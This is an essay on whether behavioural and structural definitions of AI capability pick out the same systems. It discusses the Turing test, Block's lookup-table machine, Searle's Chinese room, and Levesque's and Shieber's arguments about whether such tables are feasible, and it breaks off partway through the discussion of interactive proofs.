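# Behavioural and structural definitions of AI capability, and whether they pick out the same systems

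## What does it mean to define a capability by behaviour or by structure?

A capability of an AI system is something the system can do, such as sort a list, play chess or hold a conversation. Under a behavioural definition, any system that gives suitable outputs for the relevant inputs has the capability, whatever is inside it. A structural definition requires the system to work in a certain way, using a particular algorithm or internal organisation. Words like "planning", "understanding" and "intelligence" have definitions of both kinds, which are easy to confuse. For example, someone might conclude that a program must be looking ahead because it plays strong chess.

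Philosophers of mind have long asked whether that step is safe, and AI researchers have taken up the question more recently. *Behavior versus structure*, an essay from agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it takes to be an agent), explains why it matters in practice. A test shows a system's outputs on only some inputs, and its outputs on the rest depend on what is inside it. According to the essay, a system with the internal structure of an agent will keep acting like one in untested situations, while a system that merely looked like an agent during the test may not.

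### Functions, algorithms and Marr's levels

Mathematicians define a function as a set of ordered pairs, each an input together with its output. Two functions are equal when they have the same pairs, so x + x and 2x are the same function, although adding a number to itself and multiplying it by two are different operations. *Behavior versus structure* applies this idea to AI by defining a system's behaviour as the function from its observations to its actions. This function does not include how the system arrives at its actions.

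For a system with a memory, "input" has to mean the whole history of inputs so far. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a machine with a wheel that turns by a third every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Whether the lamp is on depends on how many seconds the lever has left the wheel free, not just on the lever's present position. A similar machine could have a wheel with six positions that moves a sixth of a turn at a time and lights its lamp in two opposite positions. If the two wheels start in matching positions, their lamps agree for every possible history of the lever, even though one machine has three internal states and the other has six.

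Behaviour in this sense also includes what a system would do with inputs it never receives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle took words like "know" and "clever" to stand for dispositions, which he compared with brittleness. A glass is brittle even if no stone ever hits it. Similarly, a sorting program can sort before anyone has run it, and a record of what a system has done so far is only a sample of its behaviour.

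Structure is what goes on inside a system to produce its behaviour: the algorithm, the internal states, and how those states cause one another and the outputs. A definition is behavioural if any two systems with the same behaviour either both meet it or both fail it. It is structural if it mentions how the behaviour comes about, so that two systems with the same behaviour can differ on it. For example, both wheels meet the behavioural definition "lights its lamp once in every three free seconds", but only Turing's wheel meets the structural definition "has exactly three internal states".

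The vision scientist David Marr drew a finer distinction in *Vision* (1982). He argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires describing what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical device that carries out the algorithm. His example was a supermarket cash register. It adds because addition is the only operation that fits the ordinary rules of paying, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods does not change the bill. Its algorithm adds decimal digits from right to left and carries when a column exceeds nine. The register carries out this algorithm with wires and transistors, but a child can follow the same method using a brain.

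Behaviour, as defined here, is the mapping at Marr's top level, without his account of why that mapping is the appropriate one. Structure is mostly his middle level, and hardware matters only where it changes which states cause which. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run the standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe. An electronic computer running the same algorithm differs from theirs in material and speed, but hardly in structure.

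### Two ways to sort a list

For any mapping that a computer can compute, there are infinitely many algorithms that compute it, and sorting shows how much the choice between them can matter. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing each item with the next and swapping the two if they are out of order. Each pass moves the largest remaining item to its place, so the next pass can stop one item earlier. Merge sort keeps splitting the list in half until it has single items. It then joins the pieces in pairs, always taking the smaller of the two items at the front.

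Bubble sort and merge sort both turn the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but they make different numbers of comparisons. Bubble sort makes three on its first pass, two on its second and one on its third, for a total of six. Merge sort makes one to turn 4, 2 into 2, 4, another to turn 3, 1 into 1, 3, and three more to merge the pairs, for a total of five.

The difference is trivial with four items, but it grows with the number of items. For n items, bubble sort needs up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and merge sort about n log₂ n. At 1,000 items, that is up to 499,500 comparisons for bubble sort and about 10,000 for merge sort (the exact maximum for merge sort is 8,977). At 2,000 items, it is up to 1,999,000 for bubble sort and about 22,000 for merge sort.

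The two programs behave the same at every list length if behaviour means only the list they return, but not if it also includes how long they take. Which one is faster depends on the list. On a list of 1,000 items already in order, a bubble sort that stops after a pass without swaps finishes in 999 comparisons, while merge sort still makes about 5,000.

Whether two systems have the "same behaviour" depends on what we choose to observe, so no single definition of the term is correct. Each time we widen what we observe, some facts about structure also become facts about behaviour. For example, running time is a property of an algorithm, but it is also part of what the system does if we count time as an output. The same applies to memory use and power consumption.

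Whether two sorting algorithms behave the same depends on what we count as part of the returned list. *Behavior versus structure* offers bubble sort and quicksort (a fast method) as algorithms with exactly the same behaviour, which is true for plain numbers. But when sorting a list of people by age, some efficient versions of quicksort may reverse two forty-year-olds whom bubble sort would leave in their original order. An observer who reads only the ages will see no difference.

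Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm that the brain might use to match the images from the two eyes. Evidence mainly from experiments on perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, and they proposed another without changing their underlying theory of what the brain computes.

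### Turing's imitation game

The classic behavioural criterion comes from Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the original game, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. In the now familiar version, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and must tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* rightly distinguishes this prediction from the test itself, whose time limit and pass rate can be adjusted.

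Turing's choice of a teleprinter determines what the interrogator can observe. It hides voice and body, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, but it leaves timing and errors visible. In his specimen dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine could give itself away by being too fast and accurate, so Turing expected its program to make deliberate mistakes.

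Experimenters now add the delays themselves. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a delay of about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, plus time for reading and thinking. In the chat game in *Who are you?* (2026), the system waited at least ten seconds before each reply and then displayed it at 40 words per minute. Without such delays, an interrogator could judge by response time and ignore the conversation.

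Language models do well on Turing's test if we set aside his deadline. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator talk for five minutes to a person and a system at the same time. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, under instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. They were therefore right in only 27 per cent of those games, far below Turing's 70 per cent. But the same result shows that GPT-4.5 behaved differently from people. A system that interrogators could not tell from a person would be taken for the human about half the time, as Llama 3.1 roughly was, at 56 per cent. Something in GPT-4.5's replies set it apart from the real people, and interrogators mistook that difference for a sign of being human.

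Systems with similar scores can also behave differently. In the same experiments, GPT-4o, used as a baseline, won 21 per cent of its games and ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, though the two give different replies.

Whether a system passes a behavioural test can depend on which behaviour is observed. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken version of the Turing test, in which judges took human speakers for human 86.7 per cent of the time in English and the best system 37.8 per cent of the time. The models and procedure differ from those of Jones and Bergen, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of voice. The results still show that passing in text does not guarantee passing in every medium.

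On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Turing made a fairly modest claim about evidence, that a machine's success in the imitation game gives good grounds for crediting it with intelligence like ours. He did not hold that failure counts against a machine, since it might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Philosophers have also discussed a much stronger thesis, that success is logically sufficient for having a mind. The best-known objection to the test is aimed at this stronger thesis, and describes a machine that only retrieves a stored answer for every possible input.

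The stronger thesis draws on philosophical behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to have dispositions to behave in certain ways. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast between theories that allow "whatever works" to link stimulus to response and theories that require the right computational processes in between.

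The word "functionalism" can mislead here, because a function in the mathematical sense is just a set of input-output pairs, which is what a behaviourist definition uses. Functional definitions also mention the internal states between input and output, so they are generally structural. There is a good reason to include these states, which goes back to Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm in the 1950s. Someone who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella only if she also believes that it might rain, so no list of umbrella-taking behaviour can define the desire without mentioning the belief.

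### When do two definitions pick out the same systems?

Suppose one researcher defines planning by behaviour, another defines it by structure, and a third objects that they are talking about the same systems. The third researcher could mean that the two definitions have the same meaning, that they differ in meaning but in fact apply to the same systems, or that they differ in meaning but would apply to the same systems in every possible case.

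The extension of a general term is the class of all the things it is true of, and two definitions with the same extension are coextensive. The standard example comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which describes "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". Finding out whether creatures with hearts also have kidneys requires examining animals, because the answer doesn't follow from the meaning of "heart".

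Quine wrote that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are perhaps true of the same things, and he was right to be cautious. For biological reasons, the two terms apply to nearly the same animals in the wild, but a patient who has lost both kidneys can live on dialysis. Similarly, behavioural and structural definitions of a capability may pick out the same systems in familiar cases but different ones among machines. Turing pointed out that examiners already use something like his game, the viva voce, to discover whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". That practice rests on long experience with human candidates. We would need to investigate how far it carries over to machines, since the meaning of "understand" will not settle that.

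Agreement in every possible case is harder to define. Quine distrusted the word "necessarily" because he thought people could understand it only if they already understood what it is for a statement to be true by meaning alone, and he rejected that notion. For machines, we can avoid this difficulty by naming the class of cases. "Every program that sorts" is definite enough for a proof, and so is "every program that sorts any 1,000 items within 20,000 comparisons".

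Whether a behavioural and a structural definition pick out the same systems depends on the class of systems considered. Suppose the behavioural definition is "sorts" and the structural definition is "sorts by merging". Among all programs, the two differ, because bubble sort meets the first but not the second. On a computer where the only sorting program happens to be merge sort, they pick out the same program by accident. If the behavioural definition also includes the limit of 20,000 comparisons, bubble sort no longer meets it, but other efficient methods still do, so the limit rules out some structures but leaves more than one.

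Do behavioural and structural definitions of a capability pick out the same systems, whether the capability is as narrow as sorting or as broad as general intelligence? And does the answer change when time, memory and data are finite, as they are for every real machine?

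## Does a table of stored answers have the capability it displays?

A single example can show that two definitions differ. If a system could behave exactly as an intelligent being would without being intelligent, then no behavioural definition of intelligence is right. The usual example is a lookup table, a machine that only retrieves stored answers.

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is odd if the string has an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. There are eight strings of three digits, so a table of their parities has eight entries, such as even for 011 and odd for 111. A switching machine can find the parity without storing any answers. It starts at "even", reads the digits one at a time, and switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a one. The table and the machine give the same answers for all eight strings, but only the machine works them out.

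It matters little whether a table of eight entries can really tell odd from even, but the question matters more when the entries are conversations. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), traces the idea of a table of conversations to a casual remark by John McCarthy in 1956 and credits the philosopher Ned Block with the first thorough analysis, in 1981.

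### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them might be intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

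Block first makes the behavioural definition as strong as he can. Defining intelligence as passing Turing's test would make it depend on how gullible the judges are, so he supposes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning minds. He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, has the capacity without showing it. Intelligence, at least in conversation, then becomes the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

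Strictly, this definition is no longer purely behavioural, since spelling out a capacity means mentioning internal conditions, such as working nerves or an intact fuse. Block accepts this because he thinks the definition fails anyway. Older objections to behaviourism don't apply to it. One was that people can pretend to be in pain when they aren't, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

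Block's machine is meant to hold an hour-long typed conversation by looking up stored replies. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which at least one party makes sense. To make the replies convincing, they might base them on what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth.

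A smaller version stores a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point in the conversation. Block's later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, gives examples of the entries. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, the simulated aunt refers the question to her nephew, the professor. If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she says her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

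The programmers have to foresee everything so that the machine only has to match strings. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He thinks the same method would work for all of a robot's behaviour, because eyes and ears that distinguish finitely many signals can receive only finitely many sequences of them in a given time.

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then every possible system with that capacity is intelligent.
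2. A table machine with that capacity is possible, and it could match an intelligent person in everything it does and would do during the conversation.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly.
5. Since the machine and the person behave alike, the difference between them must lie in how they produce their behaviour.

Block admits that his first description doesn't quite establish the match in premise 2, because a sensible reply might not be the one a particular person would give. He suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

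Premise 1 treats the definition as a claim about what intelligence is, so Block can grant that nobody could build the table, as long as it is logically possible. Anyone who reads the definition as a claim about real machines will reject that premise. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its behaviour is faultless, which conflicts with premise 2. McDermott thinks premise 3 is unjustified. Functionalists and John Searle can accept the whole argument, though Searle wants a stronger conclusion.

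### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the table machine displays belongs to its programmers. When it makes a pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block doesn't think this argument rules out intelligent machines altogether, even though people design every computer. Anyone who builds an intelligent machine, Block says, will presumably give it ways of learning and solving problems, and what it then does with them will be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not the parents.

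Another objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He answers with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game with the second, copies the second's reply back to the first, and continues this way to the end. Anyone watching one board would think Jones brilliant, but would change their mind on learning his method, without changing what they meant by "brilliant". We usually judge intelligence by performance, but we already accept that performance can mislead.

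Block considers the machine unintelligent because of how it processes information, not because its answers were copied, as the chess story might suggest. He says in a footnote that a table formed by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind. If copying were the problem, intelligence would depend on a system's history, and two systems with the same structure could differ in intelligence because their contents had different origins.

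That makes the fault structural, but Block says little about what a better structure would be. He suggests a "richness" of processing that might have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He can still refute a definition without replacing it, just as a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody had a better one. He also doesn't claim that there is one right structure. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose psychology works quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because of that difference. His argument excludes at least one way of producing behaviour and leaves the rest open, so it doesn't provide a structural definition to replace the behavioural one.

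### Is there a fault in the machine's behaviour?

Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He therefore takes the example to support a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. Following Wittgenstein, he says that for the purposes of psychology there may be chaos inside.

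This is a good objection if the machine does, or would do, something that reveals what it is. It can't discuss this morning's news if its programmers finished last year, but Block replies that ignorance of the news is not stupidity, and that the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. A tree with one reply per remark will also repeat itself word for word if two judges say the same things, so McDermott stipulates that judges must not compare notes. But he points out that any program will do this if someone resets it to its starting state after each interview.

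The comparison with the suitor concerns where the words come from. We would think less of his speech once we knew that another man was whispering it to him. But an eloquent suitor could have said the same words and been ready with the same answers, so the origin of the words is not part of behaviour if behaviour means outputs as a function of inputs. Someone can use "linguistic behaviour" more broadly, so that reciting and speaking one's mind count as different behaviour even when the words are the same. A definition that uses the word this way is not behavioural in the sense that Block attacks, because two systems with the same outputs could differ in behaviour. I would not call that difference chaos inside, since it matters a good deal how the words got there.

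### McDermott's rules for making the table

McDermott questions whether the table machine is as stupid as it looks. He argues that we have focused on the simple program that searches the table, when we should be comparing the whole table to a person. He also sets three ground rules for imagining it.

The table must be exhaustive. Block once suggested that a smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary person. McDermott objects that such tricks are programming, and that a program with enough of them to pass the test might not be stupid. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name needs only one branch, but it then has a memory.

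The table must also not come from people acting out all the conversations, which is how Block imagined it. McDermott starts with an actor who answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. He then imagines a crowd of actors who prepare a reply to everything the judge might say next, then a bigger crowd who stay two remarks ahead, and so on until they have prepared the entire hour in advance. He sees no point along the way at which the judge stops talking to the actors. Block saw an important difference between his machine and a two-way radio, because the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions and the programmers never do, but McDermott considers this only a longer delay.

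Finally, we must leave open the possibility that a computer program could model a person's mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. If no program could do this, he argues, there would be no point in discussing programs that pass the test.

Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha and is as intelligent as she is. McDermott shows that a compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, could turn it into Block's table by steps that never change its behaviour. In the parity example, if the switching machine will only get three digits, we can replace its repeated instruction with three copies, one per digit. We can then split the program into one branch for a first digit of zero and another for a first digit of one. In each branch we know whether the machine would be at "odd" or "even", so the program no longer has to keep track. Splitting on the second and third digits in the same way gives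 eight branches, each with its answer already written in, and these are the eight entries of our table.

The Aunt Bertha program also runs in a loop, in which it reads a remark, reacts to it in light of its beliefs, updates those beliefs and waits for the next remark. Because the conversation lasts an hour, the loop can run only a limited number of times, and the compiler can write out a branch for every remark the judge could make at each turn. McDermott finds no plausible point in this process at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

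I don't think this follows. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes bald, although no single strand makes the difference. Every step preserves the program's behaviour, but Block's claim is that preserving behaviour may not preserve intelligence. Building the table also requires doing the program's work in advance. Someone or something has to apply the switching rule to all eight strings to fill in the parity answers, and the compiler has to run Aunt Bertha's program on every possible conversation to fill in her replies. McDermott calls the transformation mindless, but if running her program amounts to thinking, then running it in advance does too. The finished table is then a record of thinking that has already happened, which was McDermott's reason for disqualifying the table made by actors.

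McDermott is more convincing when he argues that we can learn little about the machine from a diagram of the tree. Any computer that runs for an hour has finitely many possible histories, and if it keeps track of the conversation, it will almost never return to an earlier state. A diagram of its possible histories would therefore branch just like Block's tree, even if the computer were working out each reply. We have to know how a machine gets from one state to the next before we can call it a lookup table.

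### Why functionalists can accept the example

Functionalists hold that something is a belief because of its causal role. Aunt Bertha's belief that her husband is called Herb should affect what she says when the judge asks his name, when she tells a story about him, and when someone calls him Harry. In McDermott's imagined program, a single stored record affects all these replies. After compilation, the record is gone and the name "Herb" appears separately in a huge number of branches. Changing the record in the original program would change every reply that depends on it, but changing one branch of the table changes only that branch.

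The parity machines differ in the same way. After reading 01 or 10, the switching machine is in the same state, "odd", and that state determines what it will answer after the next digit. A table arranged as a tree reaches a different place after 01 than after 10, and stores separate answers under each. Tampering with the switching machine's "odd" state would spoil its answers after both 01 and 10, while tampering with one of the two places in the tree would spoil only the answers stored there.

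A functionalist can say that the table machine lacks beliefs because nothing in it plays the causal role of a belief. McDermott reports that the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use Block's machine this way in their textbook. They reject input-output functionalism, the view that the right inputs and outputs are enough for a mind, and object that the machine's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. The example refutes definitions that mention only inputs and outputs, but it does not refute definitions by internal causal role, because the table and the person differ in that respect.

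Block hoped to challenge functionalists, some of whom had defended their view by arguing that internal differences that never show up in behaviour can't matter to intelligence. They can't hold that and also accept his verdict that the table isn't intelligent. In a later chapter, Block also concludes that there can be a mental difference without any behavioural difference, which even some philosophers who reject behaviourism had denied. If he is right, behavioural and structural definitions of intelligence differ in meaning and also pick out different systems when we consider every logically possible machine.

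### Searle's Chinese room

The most famous argument related to Block's goes much further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes how John Searle, in 1980, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. He gets so good at this that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

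Block objects to the sort of program his machine runs, whereas Searle argues that no program is enough, however sophisticated its rules. Searle later set out his argument in three premises. First, programs are formal, meaning they handle symbols only by their shape. Second, minds have contents, or meanings. Third, manipulating shapes does not by itself produce meaning. He concluded that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

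A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't. McDermott objects in the same way to attending to the search program instead of the table. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others ask what would happen if the program reproduced the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

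Searle's water pipe example shows how strongly he disagrees with the functionalists. The pipes have the same formal organisation as the speaker's brain, so he would reject a structural definition that mentions only algorithms and how states cause one another, as well as the behavioural definition. He thinks understanding requires causal powers equal to those of a brain, and that running a program can't supply them.

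Block has his own doubts about machines that run the right program. He describes a robot that gives the answers you would give because a tiny person inside, who speaks only Chinese, consults a Chinese manual of your psychology. Asked for its favourite philosopher, the robot says "Heraclitus", though the person inside understands neither the question nor the answer. Block would still count some systems of this kind as intelligent, so he doesn't rule out that symbol manipulation can produce thought. He objects to this robot because its states don't cause one another in the way our mental states do.

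He also warns that our intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing around you had anything to do with experience. This warning counts heavily against the Chinese room argument, which relies on our seeing no understanding in a man shuffling symbols. It counts less against Block's table, because we can identify what the machine lacks, which is any process that combines information to arrive at a reply. One can accept Block's conclusion and reject Searle's, as most functionalists would.

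### Capability without intelligence

Block's argument depends on his machine having the capacity to reply sensibly in conversation. He says that a two-way radio lacks this capacity because the person at the other end supplies the replies. So if "capability" means being able to produce the right outputs, the table has the capability it displays, even though it has no intelligence.

Whether a table "can" do something therefore depends on the verb. A table can answer questions, translate the sentences it contains or give the parity of three digits, because these verbs describe results. "Reason", "plan" and "work out" describe how someone gets to a result, and the table does none of these things. Some verbs, such as "calculate", are hard to place. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), Hauser argues that his pocket calculator really has arithmetical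 abilities and that calculating seems to be a kind of thinking, while Rapaport replies that mere calculating isn't thinking. They could agree on what the calculator can do with sums and still disagree about whether it thinks.

For many purposes, we only care about the result. Block himself remarks that to find out whether a machine is good at diagnosing pneumonia, we should look at how well it diagnoses pneumonia, not whether it does so as a person would. A table with the right diagnosis for every possible patient would be as useful as a doctor for that job.

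But we also need to say how far a capability extends. The table of eight parity answers has no entry for 0110, and Block's machine can't continue a conversation beyond an hour. Block points out that people have limits too, since they die and nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. If people had unlimited memory and never lost the wish to continue, perhaps they could go on forever, while the machine still could not. Block accepts this difference but says that a behaviourist can't use it, because describing it means separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation.

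The switching machine needs no extra memory for a longer string, only time and parts that last. A person counting ones will eventually make a mistake or stop. When we say that this person can still tell the parity of a string of any length, we mean that the counting method works for any length, leaving aside the memory and patience needed to carry it out.

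## Does it matter that the table could never be built?

Block's table is logically possible, but nobody could build it. Some computer scientists think this matters, because if every machine that could be built to hold a good conversation has to work out its replies, then we can learn something about how a machine works by talking to it, even if we couldn't in every conceivable world.

A parity table for strings of n digits needs 2ⁿ entries, which is about a million for twenty digits and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The switching machine needs only two states for any length.

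### The Summation Room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaces conversation with addition, because we know exactly what a book for adding has to contain. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book of instructions. Someone passes in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back their sum.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then to the section that matches the second, and continues through all twenty numbers to a single entry. That entry is the correct sum, and the reader copies it out. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person isn't adding, and wouldn't be even after memorising the whole book.

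Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque estimates (the usual estimate is 10⁸⁰), each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Leaving most of the entries out doesn't help. He thought the largest store anyone could build in 2009 would hold about 10²⁰ numbers, so a random list would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of being in it.

Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures. The first is to look up two digits in a ten-by-ten grid, which gives a two-digit result for any pair, such as 15 for 7 and 8. The results in this grid are the only answers the book stores.

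The second procedure uses the grid three times to add a single digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 158, the reader looks up 7 and 8, gets 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. The reader then looks up the carried 1 with the 5 of 158, gets 06, writes down the 6 and carries the 0. Finally, the reader looks up the carried 0 with the 1 of 158 and gets 01, so the answer is 165.

In the third procedure, the reader goes down a column of twenty digits and adds each one to a running total. The fourth applies this to all ten columns from right to left. If the first column comes to 093, the reader writes down 3 and starts the next column at 009. At the last column, the reader writes down all three digits of the total.

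The whole task takes 600 look-ups, three for each of the 200 digits on the sheet. The reader doesn't have to know that the marks are numbers, and Levesque suggests we could disguise them with unfamiliar symbols. He still thinks anyone who memorised Book B would know how to add, since children learn much the same method at school.

### Would every workable book teach its reader to add?

Levesque claims that no other book small enough to exist gives the right sums by a trick. He considers Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, which he estimates is just about possible. The reader uses it to add each number on the sheet to a running total and follows further instructions for the carried digits.

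Levesque counts Book C as addition, though it may look like a smaller Book A. In his view, it works in base ten billion, with each ten-digit number as a single digit, just as Book B works in base ten. A binary version would need a grid with only four entries. All these methods involve some looking up, so we can't tell from the size of the grid whether someone is adding.

Levesque thinks that whether someone is adding depends on whether their method extends to other lists. A reader of Book B can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, but we still say that this person can add, because perhaps one more page would make the method work for lists of any length. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single use of Book C's device would finish it, and Levesque would not call that adding. For this smaller task, we can't tell from correct sums whether someone is adding or looking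 up answers. How large a task must be before we can depends on how much storage people can build.

He supports the general claim by arguing that a reader who can't look up the whole answer must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If such a procedure works for any list, he would call it addition, however strange it was. He compares it to a method published in 1962 by Karatsuba and Ofman, which is still multiplication even though it takes only about n^1.58 steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, while the school method takes about n².

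This is a plausible argument rather than a proof, and it relies on a very broad sense of "addition". The size limit strictly implies only that a workable book must use some of its contents for more than one list, which it could do in very different ways. For example, a machine could advance a counter, like a car's odometer, by one click for every unit in every number. That takes up to 200 billion clicks, or over 6,000 years at one click per second, but the machine could be tiny. Levesque could call this addition too, but then the correct sums would rule out a table without showing whether the machine adds columns or counts clicks.

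Levesque also asks why anyone should think Chinese conversation is easier to fake than sums. This is a good question for people who imagine the rule book in Searle's Chinese room as an enormous table, but Searle's argument covers every program, including compact ones. Someone who learned Book B in disguised symbols could add without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers, and Searle would say that he is in the same position with Chinese.

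### How long could a table keep talking?

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, calculates how long a table could keep up a conversation. He first estimates how much information speech carries. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. At five characters per word and 200 words per minute, speech carries 1,000 bits per minute, or about 16.7 per second.

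After t seconds, a conversation could therefore have gone in about 2^(16.7t) different ways. A table needs at least one bit of storage for each of them, so a table with S bits can last no longer than

t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first supposes that the machine is as big as the universe. He allows it one bit for roughly every cube whose sides are one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and calls this a gross overestimate of what matter could store. The machine would then hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 37 seconds. (Shieber makes a mistake in converting the Planck length, but it adds only about a quarter of a second.)

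Most of this storage would be useless, because a signal from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. In a 37-second conversation, the machine can use only what lies within 37 light-seconds. A store of that radius could hold a table for a conversation of about 27 seconds, and shrinking the radius to 27 light-seconds would barely shorten that.

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
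| Size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume, ignoring signal time | 37 seconds |
| Same density, but signals must arrive in time | 27 seconds |
| Size of the Earth, same density | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius, same density | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The last row uses a density that Shieber calls slightly more reasonable. The times differ so little because they grow with the logarithm of the storage. Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. A table for Block's full hour would need about 10^18,000 bits.

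The exact figures depend on assumptions about speech. Block's tree needs new branches only for what the judge says, so if the judge and the machine talk for equal times, a table of the same size could cover a conversation about twice as long. Block also suggested limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. If that halved the information in each word, it would double the length again. Even with both changes, a table the size of the universe would cover less than two and a half minutes of conversation.

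### From a few answers to all the others

This calculation doesn't rule out that a machine which has just answered twenty questions used a table. A table with only those twenty answers would be tiny, and the judge might have happened to ask the questions it covered. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) addresses this problem with an idea from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, someone who asks unpredictable questions can become almost certain of a claim without checking every case.

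He compares it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the board is very unlikely to be less than half red. Similarly, suppose a machine can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge chooses k sequences at random, the chance that the machine replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

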